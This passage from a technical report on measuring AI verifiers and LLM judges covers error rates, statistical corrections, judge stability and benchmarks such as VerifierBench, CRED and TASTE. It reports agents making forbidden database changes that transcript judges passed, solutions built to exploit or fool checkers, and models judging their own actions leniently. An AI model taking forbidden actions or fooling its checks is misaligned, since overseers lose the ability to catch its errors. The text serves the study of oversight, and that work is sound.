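A low kappa can mean that the verifier is bad or that the sample is lopsided, with mostly correct or mostly incorrect work. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.42 on typical cases and 0.04 on hard ones for a model that checks database queries. To interpret that drop, a reader needs to know what share of the queries in each set was correct.

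In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using balanced accuracy to choose a model that measures how often other models do something. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a policy. One candidate model catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second has higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%) even though it misses far more violations, while the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

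For a gate, however, the verifier with the higher balanced accuracy can be the wrong choice. Balanced accuracy depends on the difference between t and f, while accepted accuracy depends on their ratio. Another example from Collot and colleagues shows this if "positive" means correct work and 200 of 1,000 items are correct. One verifier accepts 50 correct items and 20 wrong ones, while the other accepts 40 correct items and no wrong ones. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%, but a system that can try again would do far better with the second.

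Both measures also hide whether a verifier's errors are mostly false accepts or false rejects. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that verifiers with similar accuracy made opposite mistakes. On answers where all but a few designs agreed, all the errors of three OpenAI models were false rejects, and all the errors of Gemini 3.7 Flash were false accepts. A builder therefore needs the values of t and f.

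### How many wrong items are enough

Suppose a verifier accepts 5 of 50 wrong items. Its measured false accept rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 21%. If the generator is right 40% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct items, the share of accepted items that are correct could then be anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

| False accepts | Wrong items tested | Measured rate | 95% interval |
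|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 20 | 200 | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| 50 | 500 | 10% | 8% to 13% |

Adding correct items to the test does not narrow these intervals. The intervals also assume that items are independent, so 50 wrong attempts spread across five tasks provide much less information than one wrong attempt at each of 50 tasks.

If a verifier accepts none of 50 wrong items in a test, its true false accept rate could still be about 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, the level the weak generator in the previous section needed, a builder would have to test about 600 wrong items with no false accepts. Few teams are likely to check that many by hand, so claims of very low false accept rates deserve suspicion unless the ground truth comes from a program.

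### Planted errors and natural ones

When the generator is usually right, collecting its natural errors is slow, so builders often plant errors instead. They take correct work, break it in a known way, and count how often the verifier accepts it. Planted errors take little effort to make and can cover rare but serious faults.

Planting errors can bias the measured false accept rate in either direction. The rate is too low if the planted errors are crude, such as deleted lines, because these are easier to notice than errors that follow from a real misunderstanding of the task. It is too high if the planted errors are subtler than the generator's own, or if a planted change is harmless and the verifier rightly accepts the work.

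Natural errors are the right kind to test a verifier on, but the way a builder collects them can bias the result even more than using artificial errors would. Regardless of how accurate the verifier is, the measured false accept rate will be zero if all the errors come from work it rejected, and 100% if they all come from complaints about work released after it was accepted. A fair sample has to come from the generator's output before the verifier sorts it.

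A planted error also may not end up in the work, so the ground truth has to come from the finished answer. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted errors in material that models used to answer questions, then had other models check the answers. When an answer followed the false material, the checkers flagged it 84.6% of the time. Some of the answering models instead pointed out the conflict or declined to answer. Those responses account for 176 of the 209 apparent false alarms, so much of the measured false alarm rate depends on whether they count as correct.

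The model that writes the planted errors may also matter. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on flawed answers by GPT-4o, then on new flawed answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for 200 of the same questions. The judges ranked similarly on both sets, except on answers that left something out, where the rankings correlated at only 0.25. With 50 items per kind of error, the ranking on omissions may be mostly noise. But in both sets, judges that did better overall tended to do worse on omissions. In the new set, the strongest judge came last on omissions and the weakest tied for first. An average over all kinds of error would not show this.

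A sensible compromise is to measure the main false accept rate on natural errors and use planted errors to test particular faults, with a separate rate for each.

### Correcting a reported success rate

Teams often have verdicts on thousands of items and labels for only a few. If they know the verifier's error rates, they can still estimate how much of the work is correct. The verifier accepts a share pt + (1 − p)f of all work, and solving for p gives

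true share = (accepted share − f) / (t − f)

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct work (t = 0.9) and 20% of incorrect work (f = 0.2), and it accepts 70% of all the work it checks, then the share that is actually correct is (0.7 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 71%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Without the correction, the acceptance rate can be too high or too low. The same verifier accepts 48% of the work from a generator that is right 40% of the time, and 83% from one that is right 90% of the time.

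*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the verifier's measured error rates. If a verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 items, and the team measured its error rates on 50 correct and 50 wrong items, the interval for the share of items that are actually correct runs from about 62% to 84%. With 500 of each, it runs from about 66% to 77%.

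The best ratio of wrong to correct items in the labeled set depends on the verifier. If it accepts 30% of items and is three times as likely to accept a wrong item as to reject a correct one, Lee and colleagues' rule gives a ratio of about four to one.

Sometimes it is better to skip the correction and use the labels to measure the success rate directly. If a verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong work, the corrected estimate can be more precise than the direct one only when that accuracy is at least about 85%, even with unlimited unlabelled items. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

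### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by t − f, so a weak verifier magnifies errors in the inputs. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.4, a one-point change in the accepted percentage moves the estimate by ten percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes t is greater than f.

The formula can also produce impossible results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, with a false positive rate of 3.2% on 164 labelled pairs. If it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected share of similar pairs would be negative, so the researchers set negative values to zero. They applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, some of which compared items from two human reviewers, a combination missing from the labelled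 set. They assumed the error rates would still apply, which they call plausible but untested.

The biggest danger is usually applying error rates measured on one kind of work to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the base rate changes, as long as t and f stay the same. But when the generator changes, t and f often change too. Suppose a team measured t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 on an old agent. A new agent is right half the time but makes more convincing mistakes, so f rises to 0.3 while t stays at 0.9. The verifier accepts 60% of the new agent's work. Correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 57% correct, but the true share is 50%. The higher f added 5 points to the accepted share, and dividing by the old t − f, which is 0.7, increased the error to about 7 points.

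Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The verifier was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (t − f = 0.09) than Qwen's (t − f = 0.38). Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong result but left an interval more than 100 points wide.

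A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the success rate on labelled items from the same generator, then adjusts it according to the difference in accepted share between unlabelled and labelled items. The adjustment is smaller when the verifier is weaker. On the biology questions, its estimate of the difference had the right direction but was 14.9 points, about three times the true size. Fiedler recommends reporting whether a result is raw or corrected, which generator's work supplied the error rates, and the values of t and f for each model compared.

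The same problem affects new versions of an agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared model verdicts with test results for 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 software repair tasks, including 20 pairs of successive versions. Applying the correction with the older version's error rates increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Sampling noise could explain part of this increase, because the correction magnifies it too. But the verifiers also accepted more failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same tasks. A verifier can therefore become less reliable as the agent improves, which is a serious problem when it is used to decide whether an upgrade is safe.

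Li recommends labelling the current work of both versions on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the model's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between the versions by only 5%, so nearly all the precision came from the labels.

### Testing whether verdicts are stable

A verdict shouldn't depend on which answer comes first or on small changes in the instructions. Builders can test this without ground truth by rerunning the check with the two answers swapped and with the instructions reworded.

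In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang used such tests to audit the effect of changing judges. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They graded 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers from LLMBar, 894 pairs from PandaLM, 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, and 200 single answers to technical questions.

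Only two of 18 comparisons between neighboring model sizes or releases showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next one up. On LLMBar, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. On the datasets of paired answers, neighboring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Some real improvements may have been too small for these tests to detect, but a newer release can't be assumed to be more accurate without measuring it.

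Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges. Padding answers with harmless filler text affected about 13% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. A builder can run every comparison in both orders and treat inconsistent verdicts as a tie or an abstention.

A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. When Yang and colleagues ran each judge repeatedly with some randomness, the Qwen3 models mostly repeated their mistakes, with error correlations above 0.94. Taking the majority of five runs raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Repeated runs are therefore a poor way to find mistaken judges, though they work well for finding erratic ones.

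Rewording a verifier's prompt can change the balance between false accepts and false rejects while leaving accuracy nearly the same. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, false accepts made up 81% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. On the 47 answers on which the designs disagreed most, changing the amount of detail in the prompt switched an average of 17.5% of verdicts. Changing how much the model reasoned switched 13.5%, and changing the model switched 36.5%.

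The checker of database queries had a similar problem. It flagged too many good queries, and every attempt to fix the prompt made it miss bad ones instead. Removing a misleading preview from its input helped most, raising kappa on hard cases from 0.04 to 0.37. Telling the model to ignore the preview helped less. After any change like this, a builder has to measure both error rates again.

### Finding the doubtful verdicts

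Error rates are averages, so they don't tell a builder which verdicts to send to a person. In October 2026, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, proposed a way to rank individual verdicts by risk without labels. It applies to a panel of models that choose between two options by majority vote. The method, SCUR, first fits a statistical model of how each judge tends to respond, then predicts each judge's response to an item from the other judges' responses. It looks for three warning signs:

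- the predicted preference of the panel is close to even (u)
- the judges are unsure, or their responses don't match the predictions (c)
- the preference changes with the order of the answers or the wording of the criteria (s)

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to a reference set of items, and combines them:

risk = 1 − ((1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s))^(1/3)

For one LLMBar item, the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, giving a risk of 0.79. The panel had voted three to two for the wrong answer.

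Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 judges. They fitted the model on half the items, used 30% as the reference set and tested on the remaining 20%. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts among all test items and among the half with the lowest risk. The last column uses whichever of four simpler uncertainty scores did best on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | All verdicts | Safest half, by SCUR | Safest half, by best simpler score |
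|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

Ranking by risk clearly helps, but simpler scores, such as how close the panel's average probability is to 50%, provide most of the benefit. SCUR's advantage is easier to see when the judges agree. In one Chatbot Arena case, the whole panel chose the wrong answer, but the preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and SCUR gave the verdict a risk of 0.97.

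On average, SCUR gave a wrong verdict a higher risk score than a right one about 70% of the time, so many errors still got low scores. SCUR cannot detect a mistake that every judge makes confidently and under all conditions. Its scores only rank verdicts by risk, so a builder still needs some labelled items to decide how much risk to accept. Estimating error rates from agreement between judges is a separate problem, which comes up again with panels.

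### Measuring after deployment

Error rates go out of date as models, tasks and instructions change. Adding known wrong items to the verifier's normal queue and tracking how many it accepts can reveal some of these changes. The system must then remove these seeded errors before they reach a user. A sudden rise in acceptance means something about the verifier has changed, perhaps because a provider updated a hosted model without changing its name. But if the generator starts making new kinds of mistake, the seeded errors won't show how well the verifier catches them. Li points out that any fixed set of labelled items has this limitation.

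To catch new kinds of mistake, people have to audit a random sample of current work. Jarmak stresses that the sample must include ordinary accepted work, since reviewing only flagged items leaves false accepts out of the data. An audit of accepted work measures accepted accuracy directly. To estimate the two error rates, the builder also needs a sample of rejected work, and has to scale each sample up to the total number of accepted or rejected items.

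Suppose a verifier accepts 9,000 of 10,000 items, and people audit 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. They find 5 wrong items among the accepted and 80 among the rejected. Scaled up, that is about 450 wrong items among the 9,000 accepted and 800 among the 1,000 rejected, so the false accept rate is about 36%. Dividing 5 by 85 would give only 6%, because the audit sampled a much larger share of the rejected items. The 36% estimate is still rough, since 5 wrong items in 100 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 2% to 11% among accepted items, which puts the false accept rate between about 20% and 56%.

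Abstentions and technical failures need their own entries in the log. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reran eight judges with a flag for each failure and found failure rates of 20.6% for Gemma-2 and 14.1% for Phi-3 that the first run had not logged. Forcing the judges to output numbers almost eliminated those failures but made two other models fail on 92 and 112 of 320 items.

Hidden fallback rules can also distort results. Yang and colleagues tested debates between judges and saw accuracy rise by up to 32 points. However, their software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer and did not log these cases, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

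Jarmak proposes a record for every verdict that contains:

- an identifier for this particular check
- the exact version of the work and of the code it was applied to
- the version of the verifier, its configuration and the environment it ran in
- the time and a link to the raw output
- a status of accepted, rejected or indeterminate

"Indeterminate" covers cases where nobody can show that the verifier ran on the intended work, for example because a test timed out or the model received only part of a file. The check then has to be run again. Each retry gets a new identifier but keeps the same version of the work, so the log shows how many tries a pass took. Without that count, a system that retries until it gets a pass would look the same as one that passed the first time. A pass never carries over to a new version of the work, however small the change.

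These records show when to measure again. If the verifier's model or instructions change, the builder can run the new verifier on the existing labelled items and check where it disagrees with the old one. If the generator changes, the old labels describe work that the system no longer produces, so people have to label new work.

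## How reliable current verifiers are on different tasks

In tests published in 2026, the best verifier found 99% of the errors planted in a set of economics papers, while the best judge of AI safety research proposals agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of these tests measure only one kind of mistake, such as missed errors or false alarms, so their results can't be compared directly.

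### Research papers

Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, far more than it could afford to have people review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests whether models can check such papers, using a benchmark called CRED built around a codebook of research errors. A paper might claim, for example, that it used data from the US Census Bureau and found an effect of 15 percentage points. Each claim is either true or false, so a verifier can in principle catch a false one.

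The main test uses papers with one planted error each and measures recall, the share of these errors that the verifier finds. In February 2026 the best models found about 83%, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

Recall doesn't account for false alarms. A verifier that listed fifty complaints about every paper would probably find most of the planted errors, but it wouldn't be useful. Measuring precision, the share of reported errors that are real, requires a separate test in which an expert checks the verifier's findings. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran that test on an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the newer model that had 99% recall.

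Recall also falls when a paper contains more than one error. This matters more when the system uses the verdict to revise papers than when it only rejects flawed ones. If a verifier finds each of two errors 80% of the time, independently, it finds at least one in 96% of papers, which is enough to reject them. But it finds both in only 64%, so a revision loop would often leave one error in place. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too poorly calibrated for deciding which papers a person could skip.

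Another limitation is that CRED measures only how well verifiers find the kinds of error listed in the codebook. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott think the codebook covers the most important ones but don't claim that it is complete.

Until recently, models had trouble finding planted errors. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, with each error serious enough to undermine a key claim. The best model located the error in 39.1% of the 713 paper-error pairs.

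Precision is easier to measure than recall when errors occur naturally. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a model-based checker on published papers from three AI venues, and experts confirmed 83.2% of the flagged mistakes they reviewed. The checker also proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. But nobody knows how many errors it missed, because there is no complete list of the errors in those papers. This precision can't be meaningfully combined with CRED's recall, since the two figures come from different models, fields and kinds of error.

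There is less evidence on papers that rest on mathematical proofs. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* describes agents that audited 50 papers and linked each claim to code, calculations and possible faults. Authors and experts still have to judge the findings, so the audits' precision and recall have not been established. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides material for more controlled tests, with errors marked by experts in mathematics, code, science and medicine. Testers can use these marks to check whether a verifier objected to the real error or rejected a flawed solution for a bad reason.

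### Programs that models write to check agents

When models write programs to check work, the programs wrongly reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. For each of the 222 tasks in *VerifierBench*, a model received the task's instructions and environment, but no reference answer, and wrote one program to accept or reject any solution. *VerifierBench* then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, of which 1,566 were correct. Some of the correct solutions used an unusual method, and 798 of the wrong ones were deliberate attempts to exploit or fool a checker.

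The ground truth came from the checking programs of existing benchmarks, which also had faults. An audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. In 35 of those, all from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

The table shows six of the 19 models, all running in the same harness. The last column covers only the deliberate attacks.

| Model | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | Attacks accepted |
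|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 9.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

The benchmark ranks models by balanced accuracy, on which Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra are almost equal. They would behave very differently in a system that tries again after each rejection. If the generator is right 40% of the time, at least 91% of the work accepted by Terra's verifiers would be correct, against about 74% for Kimi's. (The true figures could be slightly higher, because crashes and missing verdicts count as failures to reject.)

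These averages include the reject-everything programs described in the first section. Those programs cause most of the false rejects, and they made up about a third of a separate batch written by GPT-6 Astra. If they make up the same share of the Astra verifiers in the table, the other verifiers accepted almost all correct work and at most about 8% of wrong work. Discarding the reject-everything programs would then leave a fairly good set of verifiers, but a third of the tasks would have no verifier.

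The researchers read the code of 16 faulty verifiers. One, for a bank's customer service tasks, left a harmless lookup off its list of permitted tools, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. Another counted office products with a list of keywords that didn't include headphones. The models had tested these verifiers before submitting them, but eight had never accepted a complete solution in those tests. The other eight had accepted only solutions that fitted their mistaken assumptions. On one software repair task, for example, the model tested its verifier on fixes to the file it expected but never on a legitimate fix elsewhere.

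Verifiers accepted correct work most often when they only had to check which tools an agent had called and with what arguments. Averaged over the models, the true accept rate was 79.2% on those tasks, 40.2% on code changes, and 27.7% on tasks judged by an agent's interactions or the state it left behind.

More reasoning did little to improve the overall scores. On the tool-call tasks, high effort led Astra's verifiers to accept 63 more correct solutions, but they also began accepting 128 wrong ones and stopped accepting only three wrong ones. The harness made a bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.8's score (the percentage of correct work accepted plus the percentage of wrong work rejected, minus 100) rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. The harnesses also used different reasoning settings, and each configuration wrote its verifiers only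 once, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

### Records of agents' actions and code changes

A judge that reads the transcript of an agent's work can miss a serious error that a program can easily detect. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes of simulated airline and retail customer service and logged every change to the database. A model judged each transcript, and the benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with a reference answer. The two agreed in only 56.2% of cases, though the judge was consistent, repeating its verdict 98.2% of the time.

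In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, and giving it the company's policy document didn't help. A stronger judge still passed 6. A rule that compared whether a change was expected with whether one had happened caught all 11 without using a model. With only 11 cases, the rule's true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. Someone also has to specify when a change is expected, which is easy for a refund but much harder for a request to tidy up a project.

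Im also tried checks that could stop or correct the agent during the episode. These didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, probably because the summary of evidence they received left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. As a result, the checks rejected valid requests.

Agents that operate a web browser or a desktop leave screenshots as well as text. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, from researchers at Microsoft, reports a false accept rate near zero for a verifier that goes through all the screenshots. Two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, had rates above 45% and 22%, respectively. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of the successes, a false accept rate of 45% means 57% of accepted runs are successes. At 22%, the figure is 73%.

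Scale AI examined the programs that grade office tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for computer-use agents, and found that one of their main flaws was all-or-nothing grading of long workflows. A judge that gives partial credit to a run with nine of ten steps right will disagree with such a grader, and if the grader is treated as ground truth, the disagreement will look like the judge's error.

OpenAI measured how many known bugs in code changes a reviewing model found at different token budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used, the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs. Using more tokens mainly reduced false alarms and improved the reviewer's calibration. But when the budget was cut, performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people, which is a concern for systems in which models write most of the code. The test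 also covers only bugs that people had already found, so it can't show how well the reviewer finds bugs that people overlook or whether its new complaints are right.

### Choosing between research proposals

The weakest results come from a task with no definite error to find. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

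The benchmark's labels come from ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, who scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first they agreed with researchers outside their pair on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Keeping only judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the scores, so it contains the clearest cases. On an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a judge to match.

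Noise in the labels explains little of the models' poor performance. If the labels and the other researchers were equally reliable, 77% agreement between them would mean that each matched an underlying consensus about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87% against the labels, and a model that scored 60% would match the consensus about 64% of the time.

The small sample is a bigger problem. A judge guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in nineteen tests out of twenty, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. All the other frontier models that Baig and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5, scored within two standard deviations of chance. The human estimate, based on 85 pairs, could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 85%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

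Baig and colleagues found two causes of error. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Examples of past preferences helped some models but not others. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

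A countable outcome isn't necessarily better ground truth than expert opinion. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest, and they did badly. The paper suggests that citations are a poor measure of research taste, so the poor results may be due to the measure as much as to the models.

### Why the scores differ

Verifiers score highest on tests where they can point to an error that someone else can confirm. For example, a false claim about a data source is wrong regardless of how good the rest of the paper is. Comparing two proposals, however, requires weighing importance against feasibility, and experts who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to weigh the two.

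Even on VerifierBench tasks, which have definite right and wrong answers, every model was worse at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work. A verifier can reject a solution after finding one fault, but to accept it safely, it has to know every requirement and allow for all the legitimate ways of meeting them. CRED's recall measures only how well a model finds errors, so a model with high recall could still be bad at recognizing a sound paper.

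Planted errors aren't always easy to find, so planting alone doesn't explain CRED's 99%. Early reasoning models found only about 30% of the errors on that test, and the best model on FLAWS, where the errors were also planted, found 39.1%. Planted errors may still make verifiers look better than they are, because the test's designers choose the kinds of error and the verifier may know what kinds to expect. The OpenAI code test uses natural bugs but has a similar bias, because people had already noticed those bugs.

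None of these tests varies one of these factors while keeping the rest fixed. A more direct test would run the same verifier on planted errors and on errors that authors later corrected themselves, in papers from the same field. Until someone does this, a builder can't assume that a verifier that scores 99% on planted errors will score anywhere near that on a generator's own mistakes.

### Whether a stronger generator is a better verifier

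On tasks with definite errors, newer and more capable models are usually better verifiers. CRED's recall rose with successive models, and Im's stronger judge missed fewer forbidden changes. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.1 scored 22.2, GPT-5.5 scored 46.6, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.9 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.1.

Even there, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro is an exception. It scored 22.8 on VerifierBench, below the Lite version's 26.8, because its programs accepted only 27.4% of correct work. In the comparison of judges described in the previous section, Yang and colleagues also found few significant differences between neighboring model sizes or releases. Some of the gains on VerifierBench may also come from better programming, since models must write working code as well as understand what counts as correct.

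The evidence conflicts most on research taste. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much compute for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

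So models can design experiments better than experts while hardly beating chance at predicting which proposals experts prefer. Feedback probably explains part of this difference. A model in TasteVal sees the result of each experiment and can change course, whereas a judge in TASTE has to choose before anyone has run anything. The tests also differ in what they score, which is the experiments' results in TasteVal and agreement with experts' opinions in TASTE. Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals to find out whether the experts were right, so a model that disagreed with them could be a poor judge of research or a better one, though the effect of swapping the order makes the latter less plausible.

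None of these studies compares how well a model solves a set of problems with how well it checks other solutions to the same problems, so they don't settle the question. A builder can make this comparison with a modest set of labeled tasks by having each candidate model solve them and then check a fixed set of correct and wrong solutions. If the best generator has the highest false accept rate, the system should use a different model as its verifier.

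## Choosing what does the checking and what it sees

A verifier can miss an error for the same reason the generator made it. If both misread the task in the same way or lack the same knowledge, the verifier will accept the mistake however carefully it checks. The table lists verifiers from most to least likely to repeat the generator's mistakes.

| Verifier | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to share with the generator | Cost |
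|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Slips in arithmetic or format, skipped steps | Gaps in knowledge, misreadings, anything the conversation has already settled on | Little more than the extra output |
| Same model, fresh context | The same slips, perhaps more of them | Gaps in knowledge and habitual misreadings | Reading the task and the work again |
| Model from another family | Some errors specific to the generator's training | Errors that most models make | A second model, and false alarms about things it doesn't know |
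| Model with tools | Errors that show up in files, sources or test runs | Misreadings of the task | About ten times the running time in one system |
| Program or proof checker | Every violation of its rule | Misreadings built into the rule, if a similar model wrote it | Cheap to run, hard to write well |

### How much overlap costs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a simple formula for this, as part of a theoretical model of when several agents do better than one. Let q be the share of errors that the verifier would catch if its failures had nothing to do with the generator's. Let r be the probability that the generator and the verifier share the cause of a failure. Then

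effective catch rate = q(1 − r)

and the false accept rate is 1 − q(1 − r). Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time, the verifier accepts 90% of correct work, and q is 0.8.

| Overlap r | Effective catch rate | False accept rate | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 37.5% |

With complete overlap, accepted work is slightly worse than unchecked work, because the verifier still rejects some correct answers.

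The formula is useful when a team has tested its verifier on errors the generator didn't make, such as planted errors or another model's mistakes. A false accept rate measured on the generator's own errors already includes the overlap, so applying the formula to it would count the overlap twice. A team with both measurements can estimate r. If the verifier catches 80% of other models' errors and 60% of the generator's, and the two sets of errors are equally hard to spot, r is 0.25.

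### The same model in the same conversation

Asking a model to check its answer before moving on is the easiest option to build, but the evidence for it is poor. In the work by Huang and colleagues described in the first section, models often did worse after reviewing their own reasoning. Newer reasoning models check themselves without being asked, but *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that these rechecks seldom correct an error and mostly confirm steps that were already right. This is partly to be expected from a model that is usually right, so the finding doesn't show how many errors the rechecks missed.

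A wrong draft can also do harm even after the model has recognized it as wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested this on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Even when a model correctly judged that the draft in its context was wrong, its new attempt generally still resembled the draft. Nemotron models did better, and some may benefit from spotting the bad draft.

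Models also judge work more leniently when it appears to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten frontier models often rated the same action more favorably when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. The settings included computer use, code correctness and approval of code changes. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and weak or absent for actions by people or other models. Testing a self-checking agent on prerecorded actions from another source will therefore tend to overestimate how well it checks its own actions.

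### The same model with a fresh context

A fresh context removes the draft reasoning and the appearance that the verifier wrote the work. In Anchan and Sen's model, verifiers have an advantage at handoffs between agents only if a fresh context lowers r. They call this hypothesis "plausible and not established". A fresh context adds no information, so any benefit has to come from the language model handling the same evidence differently. They propose testing this by running the same verifier prompt on the same work, once inside the generator's conversation and once outside it.

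The self-attribution result supports the hypothesis, because the action stayed the same and only its position changed. The closest test on longer pieces of work is less encouraging. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and scripts for talks), then planted five errors in each. The table shows the share of planted errors that each kind of reviewer found. It also gives F1, which combines this share with precision so that a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything.

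| Reviewer | Saw the original request | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in that conversation | Yes | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | No | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same model, fresh session as a sub-agent | Yes | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 24.0% |

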